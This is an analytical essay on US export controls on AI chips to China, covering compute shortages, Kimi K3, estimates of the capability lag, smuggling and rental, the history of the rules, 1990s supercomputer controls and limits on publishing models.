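Chips improve too. In Senate testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith said that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip at the time, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind Nvidia's 2022 H100.

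Limits on chipmaking tools take even longer to have an effect, because a factory can keep using the machines it has. They now seem to be a serious constraint. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says the equipment controls have kept SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, at an older generation of manufacturing technology.

### Where a shortage shows first

A laboratory that is short of chips can choose what to cut. If its final training run takes a tenth of its compute and it loses half its chips, it can keep that run at full size by cutting everything else by a little over half. Its next model may then score as well as planned. Benchmark scores are therefore a late sign of a shortage, which first limits how many customers the laboratory can serve and later leaves it without methods it would otherwise have found.

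Experiments are an obvious thing for a laboratory short of chips to cut. Liang explained High-Flyer's chip purchases in 2023 by saying that it had always wanted to run "larger-scale experiments". Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Tadepalli's formula gives 1.8, though both figures depend on an assumption about how well researchers can use extra chips.

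The shortage also limits training runs, but less visibly. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and speculates that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much. It finds that the gap in training compute between US and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically. The largest runs don't always produce the best models, so this gap is a poor measure of how much capability Chinese developers have lost to the shortage.

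Customers notice soonest when a company runs out of chips to serve them. This happened to Moonshot in July 2026.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 mostly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 (Krywko, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). On the voting site Arena, K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

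Within days Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. It had enough compute to train a model near the frontier, but not enough to serve it to everyone who wanted it. At one byte per parameter, a single copy of the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fills the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and a busy service needs many copies.

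Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). It had announced this plan before it paused subscriptions, so the pause did not cause the release, but a chip shortage does make open weights more attractive. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that releasing the weights lets a company use "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". He said Chinese laboratories talk about their limited compute "all the time".

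Much of that extra capacity consists of American chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) counts at least 16 companies outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Moonshot requires companies that serve K3 to negotiate terms once their annual sales pass $20 million, so it can earn money from chips it doesn't own. Outside hosting relieves the shortage for users, but it doesn't give Moonshot's researchers more chips for experiments.

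Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, part of K3's ability comes from the outputs of American models. The chips Moonshot used matter just as much to the dispute over the controls, but they cannot be identified from K3's scores or weights. If Moonshot trained K3 on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, the model would be evidence of gaps in the controls. K3 would be much better evidence that good methods can overcome the controls if Moonshot used only chips that the rules were meant to let it have.

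K3 was also much further from the frontier at hacking than at coding. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best US models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not what ordinary customers can get from them.

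If the concern is how many people have a dangerous capability, K3's improvement over earlier open models may matter more than its gap to the American ones. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June, reached only step 11 of the simulated attack. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. By the end of July, anyone with enough hardware could download and run K3.

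### How many months behind?

Estimates of the capability lag in 2026 range from weeks to nine months. CAISI (2026) made one of the more careful ones in April, when it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

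p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties by finding the values that best fitted all the results. By this measure, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro appeared to match models only two months old.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
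|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PortBench (moving software to another programming language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4-Pro almost matches GPT-5.5 on the two easier tests and falls far behind on the others. CAISI scores GPT-5.5's ability at 1,260 points and V4-Pro's at 800, a difference that multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If V4-Pro already solves it 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can do better by only about five percentage points. The same difference in ability can therefore look large or trivial, depending on how hard the test is.

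PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are also not public, so developers have had less chance to train or tune their models for them. This is a good reason to trust CAISI's result more than DeepSeek's. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. But it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

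Timing explains some of the remaining disagreement. The lag is smallest just after a Chinese release and grows whenever an American company releases something better. Two days after K3's launch, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the lag had shrunk from between six and eight months to "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). K3's hacking results, published five days later, fit poorly with that claim, although they cover only one field and few tasks.

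In November 2025, CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was the best Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading US models. CAISI (2026) later found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was out by June 2026, so it was at most about six months behind GPT-5.2. Writing in *America and China*, from the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, on 12 November 2026, Dan Wang put the US lead at six to nine months.

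| Date | Models assessed | Source | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Open models | UK AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | 6–10 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | 8 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 months |
| Before the K3 tests | Open models | UK AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Fedasiuk, in Shen | Weeks |
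| November 2026 | Chinese laboratories | Wang, in Freedom Frequency | 6–9 months |

The estimates use different tests, so the table doesn't show a reliable trend. Still, the UK institute's two figures suggest that open models caught up somewhat. On Epoch AI's index, which also combines many benchmarks, the lag looked roughly constant up to April 2026. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. But converting that percentage into months would require knowing how fast scores on that test are rising.

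By contrast, reports in late November pointed to a growing US lead. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, said the lead was stretching from three to six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote only that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both were responding to a US crackdown that included the new rule on remote access to chips, issued on 16 November. The crackdown could hardly have weakened models that Chinese companies had already trained, so the nine-month figure is better read as a forecast. The figure is also within the range Wang gave before the rule came out.

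Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu AI, had already suggested by April that the gap was "actually widening". Heads of Chinese laboratories may gain from complaining about chips, since it can bring government support or help excuse a disappointing model. But Tang's remark is credible because his company was seeking investors, who would rather hear that it was catching up. Liang's remark that DeepSeek's problem was chip bans, not money, is also credible, because his fund had spent heavily on chips before there was any ban.

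### How large the compute gap is

Estimates of the US lead in compute depend on who is being compared.

| Published in 2026 | Comparison | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| April, Epoch AI | Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 against MiniMax's and Zhipu AI's combined | More than 10× |
| October, Parrack | The United States against China | About 9× |
| October, Parrack | One leading US laboratory against a Chinese counterpart | About 3.5× |
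| November, Wang in Freedom Frequency | The United States against China | About 7× |

The national gap is larger than the gap between individual laboratories because several American companies share the US total. Epoch AI's comparison pairs one of the richest American laboratories with two fairly small Chinese ones, so it probably overstates the gap with a company like Alibaba. National totals also depend on how analysts count rented chips. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents can count as Chinese or foreign compute, and the choice can change the ratio a great deal.

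If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a ninefold gap takes about 15 months to close and a 3.5-fold gap takes just over eight. The second figure is close to CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag. The match may be a coincidence, because distillation should shorten the lag and secret American methods should lengthen it, but it is consistent with compute still explaining much of the difference.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how US policy could change the gap between all the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through large US cloud companies. Strict enforcement would stop smuggling and unapproved rental and end the licences for Nvidia's H200. The last column here converts each ratio into time,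 assuming that efficiency improves sixfold each year and Chinese compute stays constant.

| Year | US policy | Chinese chip production | US advantage | Time for China to reach the US's current effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Transactional | | 7× | 13 months |
| 2027 | Strict | | 12× | 17 months |
| 2030 | Transactional | Weak | 5× | 11 months |
| 2030 | Transactional | Strong | 3× | 7 months |
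| 2030 | Strict | Weak | 17× | 19 months |
| 2030 | Strict | Strong | 5× | 11 months |

Strict enforcement adds less than four months to China's lag in 2027. By 2030 it adds about eight months if Chinese chip production stays weak and a little over three if it grows strongly. These estimates are based on treating each country as a single laboratory, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the actual lag. Chinese production matters about as much as US policy, since strict enforcement with strong Chinese production leaves the same fivefold gap as a transactional policy with weak production.

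### Smuggled, rented, licensed and Chinese chips

Smuggling is probably much larger than Huawei's yearly output. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so that would be equivalent to roughly a million H100s, or about 500 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3.

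A commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts smuggled chip sales at $10 billion. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 330,000 chips, a third of the SemiAnalysis figure. The SemiAnalysis figure deserves more weight because it comes from the firm's own data, while the commentary states its figure in passing. But either total could be badly wrong, because smugglers have strong reasons to hide their sales.

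Renting chips abroad was simpler, because until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally use restricted chips as long as they stayed outside China. The practice became a scandal over Megaspeed, which had bought large numbers of chips from Nvidia. Rhodium's estimates give an indirect idea of how much these routes matter. If the US total is the same under both policies, widening the gap from sevenfold to twelvefold leaves Chinese companies with about 40% less compute in 2027, from lost rental and lost H200 sales combined.

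The US government has also approved some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Its processing performance is almost ten times the export threshold, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their chip shortage in the short term, although China's own restrictions have since kept Nvidia from selling as many as it was allowed to.

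Before the US required licences for the H20, three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million of them, worth over $16 billion. The Institute for Progress calculated that this would more than double China's stock of H20s. An H20 does 16-bit arithmetic at only about 15% of an H100's speed, so for training the orders were equivalent to about 200,000 H100s. They were equivalent to considerably more H100s for serving users, where the H20's large memory helps.

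Huawei can't yet replace these sources. Feith told the Senate that the Institute for Progress estimates Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, while the United States will make 6.89 million. A B300 does very roughly 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the million smuggled H100s would equal about 400,000 B300s, or 2.5 to 6.5 years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate.

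CFR was deliberately generous in assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It found that even with production at least doubling each year, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips would improve and sell in larger numbers.

### Did the controls fail, or did nobody apply them?

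People who say that the controls failed often group together H20 and H200 sales, which the US government chose to allow, chip rental abroad, which was legal, and smuggling, which was illegal but which the government failed to stop. None of these shows that better training methods made chip limits pointless. The best candidate for such evidence is DeepSeek-V3, if DeepSeek really trained it on 2,048 H800s, though the first version of the rules allowed that chip.

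The evidence therefore fits controls that the government applied only in part. But this explanation can defend the controls only up to a point. If a million chips reached China while the controls were in force, smuggling may be too profitable for any realistic amount of enforcement to stop, and a policy that works only with perfect enforcement isn't much use.

The period after November 2026 should provide a better test. If the new rule and tighter enforcement hold, chip shortages should first lead to more paused subscriptions, fewer experiments and smaller training runs. A longer capability lag should follow, perhaps in 2027 or 2028. The increase will be hard to measure, because the expected effect of strict enforcement in 2027 is under four months, while estimates of V4-Pro's lag from two sets of benchmarks differed by six months. To measure it, researchers would need to give the same unpublished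 tests to several generations of models.

Measuring the effect of chip limits also requires separating it from the effect of limits on distillation, which is training on another model's outputs. Federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, although analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this wasn't the only explanation for the shrinking gap. American laboratories are now clamping down on distillation while the government restricts chips, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either measure could be responsible. Comparing companies would help, because the two measures should affect different laboratories. The new chip rule should hurt a laboratory that relied on rented Nvidia chips more than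 one that already trained on Huawei's, while the clampdown on distillation should hurt any laboratory that relied on American models' outputs, whatever chips it used.

Money is another possible cause of the compute gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage at Chinese laboratories to both limited capital and export controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025. Some gap would exist without controls, though Alibaba might spend more if it could buy the chips it wanted. Chip prices could help distinguish the two causes. If Chinese buyers pay far more than the normal price for the same Nvidia chip, the controls are keeping chips from companies that can afford them. If legal chips go unsold at the normal price, the limit is more likely to be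 money or Beijing's own restrictions.

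## Whether rules can keep pace with technique

Several of the ways around the chip controls were legal when companies began to use them. A regulator can restrict only what it can describe, so an export rule usually limits something measurable, such as how many operations a chip performs per second. Chip designers then build products just inside the limit. As engineers learn to do more with those products, the limit allows more capability than the regulator intended.

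The "pacing problem" is the complaint that technology changes faster than law. Gary Marchant and colleagues examined it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can still change its course cheaply but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem but could make Collingridge's dilemma worse, because a government that acts earlier knows less about the technology's effects.

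The US government has faced both sides of the dilemma. It wrote its first AI chip rule eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had to guess which properties of a chip would matter most. By the time it restricted remote access to chips four years later, data centres in other countries were already serving Chinese customers.

### The October 2022 rule and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, released the first chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, on 7 October 2022. Its stated aims were to limit China's use of advanced chips for military modernization, weapons design and surveillance. Under the rule, officials would normally refuse a licence to send a restricted chip to China.

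The rule restricted a chip only if it was both fast and well connected. It measured speed by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, and set the limit at 4,800. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800 (989 × 16). The connection limit was 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). This limit made sense because a chip that exchanges data slowly is less useful in a large training cluster.

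Nvidia responded with chips for China that kept their processing speed but had slower connections to other chips. About a month after the rule came out, it had the A800, a version of its older A100. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023) says the two differed only in connection speed, which was cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed by March 2023, and the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* (2023) reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it.

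The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap on 17 October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The bureau therefore dropped the connection test, which Nvidia had designed its chips for China around, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Officials credited a new test of performance density with catching the A800 and H800, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. But both chips scored above the performance threshold of 4,800, so removing the connection test was enough to catch them.

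Fourteen months later, DeepSeek published V3. Its report explained in detail how to work around the H800's slow connections, but the bureau had already concluded that this slowness was not much of an obstacle. The method therefore didn't surprise the regulator, but Chinese companies kept the H800s they had already bought. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) concludes that DeepSeek got its hardware through "gaps and lags in export control policy".

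### Designing a limit that is harder to avoid

The bureau added the density test to try to anticipate the next workaround. Density is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Suppose a designer replaces one chip that scores 4,800 with three that score 1,600 each. Each small chip is well under the main limit, but a buyer who connects all three has the same computing power. Each also has about a third of the large chip's area, and so about the same density. The 2023 rule therefore restricts any data-centre chip that scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92.

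The bureau also created a separate band for chips just below these limits. Exporters must notify the government before sending such a chip to China, and officials have 25 days to decide whether it needs a licence. The band starts at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just over 1% outside the band. The bureau had changed the limits so that chipmakers couldn't avoid them as easily by slowing a chip's connection or making the chip smaller, but the limits still didn't cover memory, and the H20 had plenty of it.

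More elaborate rules also have drawbacks. The bureau received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or give up legitimate trade to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified some of the calculations. Simple limits are easy to obey but also easy to design around, and regulators probably can't avoid this trade-off altogether.

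### How long the repairs took

The table gives the time between a gap becoming public and the government acting on it. The last column shows how much more capable training on the same chips would become in that time if efficiency rose sixfold a year.

| Gap | Became public | Government acted | Interval | Efficiency gain meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months | 5× |
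| H800 | March 2023 | October 2023 | 7 months | 3× |
| H20 | November 2023 | April 2025 | 17 months | 13× |
| Chinese use of foreign data centres | October 2023 at the latest | November 2026 | 37 months | 250× |

The ByteDance team took eight weeks to beat the score DeepSeek had reached with R1-Zero's method on the same open model. The quickest of these fixes to the rules took almost four times as long. The comparison somewhat overstates the engineers' speed, because they were training a medium-sized model, and published work at R1's full scale took 18 months. Even so, that is only half the time the government took to restrict remote access.

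That delay happened even though the bureau knew about the problem. In its 2023 rule, the bureau had already mentioned credible reports that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres outside China, and had asked cloud companies to suggest how to respond.

Legal procedure explains little of the delay either. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirements to propose a rule, consult the public and wait before enforcing it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) states. Some of the 2022 restrictions took effect on the day the bureau released them. Companies complained, but the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment.

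### Changes of mind

The US government spent much of the time disagreeing internally about what the rules should achieve. It began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would grant them. In January 2026 it replaced the presumption of denial for the much faster H200 with case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips that score below 21,000, more than four times the limit that normally triggers a restriction. By the end of November, Tao was describing a halt in shipments of the H200's chip family. No new training method prompted any of these changes.

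The January 2026 rule addresses a gap that the H20 exposed. It limits memory bandwidth (how quickly a chip can read its memory) as well as processing, and bandwidth matters for generating long answers. It also caps a product's shipments to China at half of its shipments to American customers, so the limit adjusts with sales and officials don't have to guess next year's figures. But the rule left the presumption of denial in place for Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a Chinese company could find it easier to get a licence for H200s in Beijing than in Malaysia.

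The US government also created uncertainty about rules it hadn't changed. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's last set of chip rules. This left companies unsure whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences for advanced chips under an older rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed on 31 May 2026, about a year later, that they did.

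Megaspeed's case suggests that enforcement had similar problems. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of the company and delayed blacklisting it for months. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November 2026, after the story became a scandal. The Treasury and the National Security Council also took over the remote-access rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that they directed and wrote it.

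A government that agreed on its aims could therefore have acted much sooner. This is a weaker defence of chip controls than it sounds, because any policy that costs companies billions of dollars will produce disagreement.

### What the November 2026 rule counts

The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that will give companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million points of performance, on the same scale as before. Data centres that already provide more than that have 90 days to obtain a licence.

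Twelve million points is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have scored about 32 million, so the rule would have covered it. But at the chip speed assumed earlier, 760 chips can repeat V3's training in a little over four months. A Chinese company could therefore stay under the limit and still train a model like V3 with the methods DeepSeek published in 2024. If efficiency improves sixfold by late 2027, the same training run will take three weeks.

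The government could lower the limit as methods improve. If training efficiency grows sixfold a year, holding capability constant would mean cutting the limit from 760 chips to about 130 after one year, 21 after two and fewer than four after three. Even if the government made each cut promptly, by the third year it would be licensing the computers of small research groups. A limit meant only to preserve a lead can stay where it is, or even rise, as long as American companies' compute grows faster than the limit.

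Some parts of the rule should stay effective for longer. It counts the chips in linked data centres together, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, and lets the commerce secretary add countries without writing a new rule.

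A likely weak point is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show their users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the exemption by arguing that such systems don't pose the same threat. But the chips that run them can often train language models too, so the exemption depends on data centre operators knowing what their customers are doing.

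### Supercomputer controls in the 1990s

The United States had already tried to limit other countries' computing in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of supercomputers, which could help design nuclear weapons. It measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a machine above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a group of countries that included China and Russia. The government raised the limit to 12,300 in 1999, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. The limit therefore rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

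Ordinary processors were improving so quickly that the old limits would soon have covered common business machines. Engineers had also learned to link ordinary computers instead of using a supercomputer. In 1994 researchers at NASA built one such cluster, called Beowulf, from 16 personal computers running the free operating system Linux, and other groups copied the design. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that controls on individual machines were ineffective because a country could link many smaller, uncontrolled ones. Published training methods could weaken today's chip controls in much the same way that free clustering software weakened those earlier controls.

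In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the US government, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart had proposed setting such a limit between a floor and a ceiling, since it would be useful only there. The floor is the performance of machines so widely available that nobody can control them, and the ceiling is the performance that important military applications require. The three put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to rise. The auditors objected in 1998 that the study had little empirical evidence that machines at the floor were uncontrollable, so even a sound framework could be used to justify a convenient limit.

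The same reasoning applies to AI chips, but the space between floor and ceiling now shrinks from both sides. Better consumer hardware raises the floor, as it did in the 1990s, and more efficient training methods lower the ceiling because a dangerous application needs less compute each year.

The parallel is poor in other respects. Many companies sold the processors in a Beowulf cluster, and anyone could buy them in a shop, whereas a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Linking ordinary computers worked well for problems that divide into fairly independent parts, but training a large model requires constant communication, so thousands of linked consumer chips would lose much of their speed. DeepSeek overcame slow connections between 2,048 data-centre chips, but doing the same with gaming cards would be much harder.

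The old supercomputer controls also concerned applications that needed a roughly fixed amount of computing power. A country that could already simulate a nuclear explosion adequately gained less from a machine ten times faster. In AI, falling behind matters even for a country with a capable model, at least to those who care about relative strength. The government raised the supercomputer limits mainly because the market had made them impractical. It relaxed the limits on the H200 while the chip was still scarce and valuable, so that decision is poor evidence that AI chips have become uncontrollable too.

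### What export law can reach

Chips are physical goods that customs officers can at least look for, but published training methods fall outside US export rules. The rules exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, even on subjects they otherwise control. When a commenter asked about the limits on Americans helping Chinese chip factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that those limits do not cover information excluded on these grounds.

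An American engineer may need a licence to privately explain controlled technical knowledge, such as how to design an advanced chip, to a colleague in Beijing. Under the exclusion, nobody needs a licence to discuss that knowledge once it is in a public paper. There is a good reason for the exclusion, since science depends on publication. Congress would also have trouble narrowing it, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. And a US law against publishing training methods wouldn't apply to DeepSeek, which publishes from China.

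The US government tried to control model weights in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a licence requirement for the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Open weights were exempt. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025), but that month the Trump administration announced that it would drop the framework. The November 2026 rule formally removed the framework, including the category for model weights.

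Better training methods would have quickly weakened this control. In January 2025, the limit seemed high enough to cover only the most advanced models, but it would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

The government then began restricting specific models by name. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

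This rule followed a product more quickly than any other in this history. It worked fast because one company ran the models on machines it owned or rented and could disconnect them. It was also the only one of these measures to restrict access to a model's outputs, which foreign rivals need to distil it. But the rule was indiscriminate. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. They recommend that such countries keep open-weight models as a hedge, so a control on American closed models may encourage American allies to adopt Chinese open ones.

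The same letter would have achieved nothing if Anthropic had published the weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

| What reaches another country | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| A published training method | Excluded as published information |
| Published weights | The January 2025 framework exempted them, and nobody can recall them |
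| Closed weights | The general control of January 2025 never came into use |
| Use of a hosted model | The June 2026 directive required licences for two named models |
| Advanced chips | Licence required for China, with case-by-case review up to about the H200's level |
| Remote use of advanced chips | Licence required above 12 million points since November 2026 |

### China's proposed controls

Chinese law could reach many of the methods and weights that American law can't. In October 2026 China proposed AI export controls. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) says the proposal was a surprise and worried users of Chinese open models. The column argues that Beijing is showing it can stop the flow of these models, though it isn't doing so for now.

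If China did stop it, the change would affect only future releases. DeepSeek's papers and the weights of V4 and Kimi K3 would stay on computers around the world. New methods would spread more slowly, including to American universities and start-ups, and the leading American companies would lose a free source of ideas. Laboratories outside China that have few chips would probably suffer more, because they can run fewer experiments of their own.

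The restrictions would hurt China as well. Moonshot relies on outside companies with American chips to serve users it can't serve itself, and those companies need the model weights to do so. Chinese laboratories would also find it harder to build on each other's work if the government restricted publication as well as exports. These drawbacks make a complete ban unlikely while Chinese companies are short of chips. If Chinese chip production grows enough to end the shortage, Beijing will have less to lose by closing its models.

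### Slow rules for slow things

Supporters of chip controls can accept most of these criticisms and still defend some of the rules. A government that takes three years to act is far too late to restrict a training method, but it may be in time to restrict a factory. The following table shows how much different things would grow in 37 months, the time it took to restrict remote access.

| What is growing | Growth in a year | Growth in 37 months |
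|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, by the sixfold estimate | 6× | 250× |
| Huawei's chip output, if it doubles every year | 2× | 8.5× |
| SMIC's total manufacturing capacity | 1.1× | 1.3× |

The last row uses figures from Tao, who reports that SMIC could process about 1.12 million wafers a month in September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. That total includes older kinds of chip, so SMIC's capacity for advanced ones may be growing at a different rate. Either way, building a factory takes years, and the most advanced machines it needs come from very few suppliers.

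The 2022 rule restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and the equipment restrictions have held up better. Nvidia could meet a limit on connection speed in about a month by changing a product. SMIC couldn't replace missing lithography machines that way, and four years later it still makes Huawei's chips with an older generation of technology. DeepSeek's methods let a laboratory do more with each chip SMIC makes, but they don't help SMIC make more chips.

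The November 2026 rule also puts more of the burden on factories. A factory outside China that makes an advanced processor must presume the processor is a restricted AI chip unless there is good evidence otherwise. The new rule leaves designers from China and some other countries fewer ways to supply that evidence. Regulators don't need to revise such a presumption each time a company changes a chip's design, because the designer has to show that the chip isn't restricted.

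Controls on factories depend on the cooperation of the other countries that make the equipment. They also achieve much less if China expands its own chip production anyway.

Rules that take years to have an effect also have to start early. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether AI systems that improve themselves will give one country a decisive lead within months or have effects that build up gradually. If the lead comes within months, new equipment controls would be of little use, because they would mostly affect chips made several years from now. The controls that matter in 2026 are the ones the government imposed in 2022, before it could know how the technology would develop.
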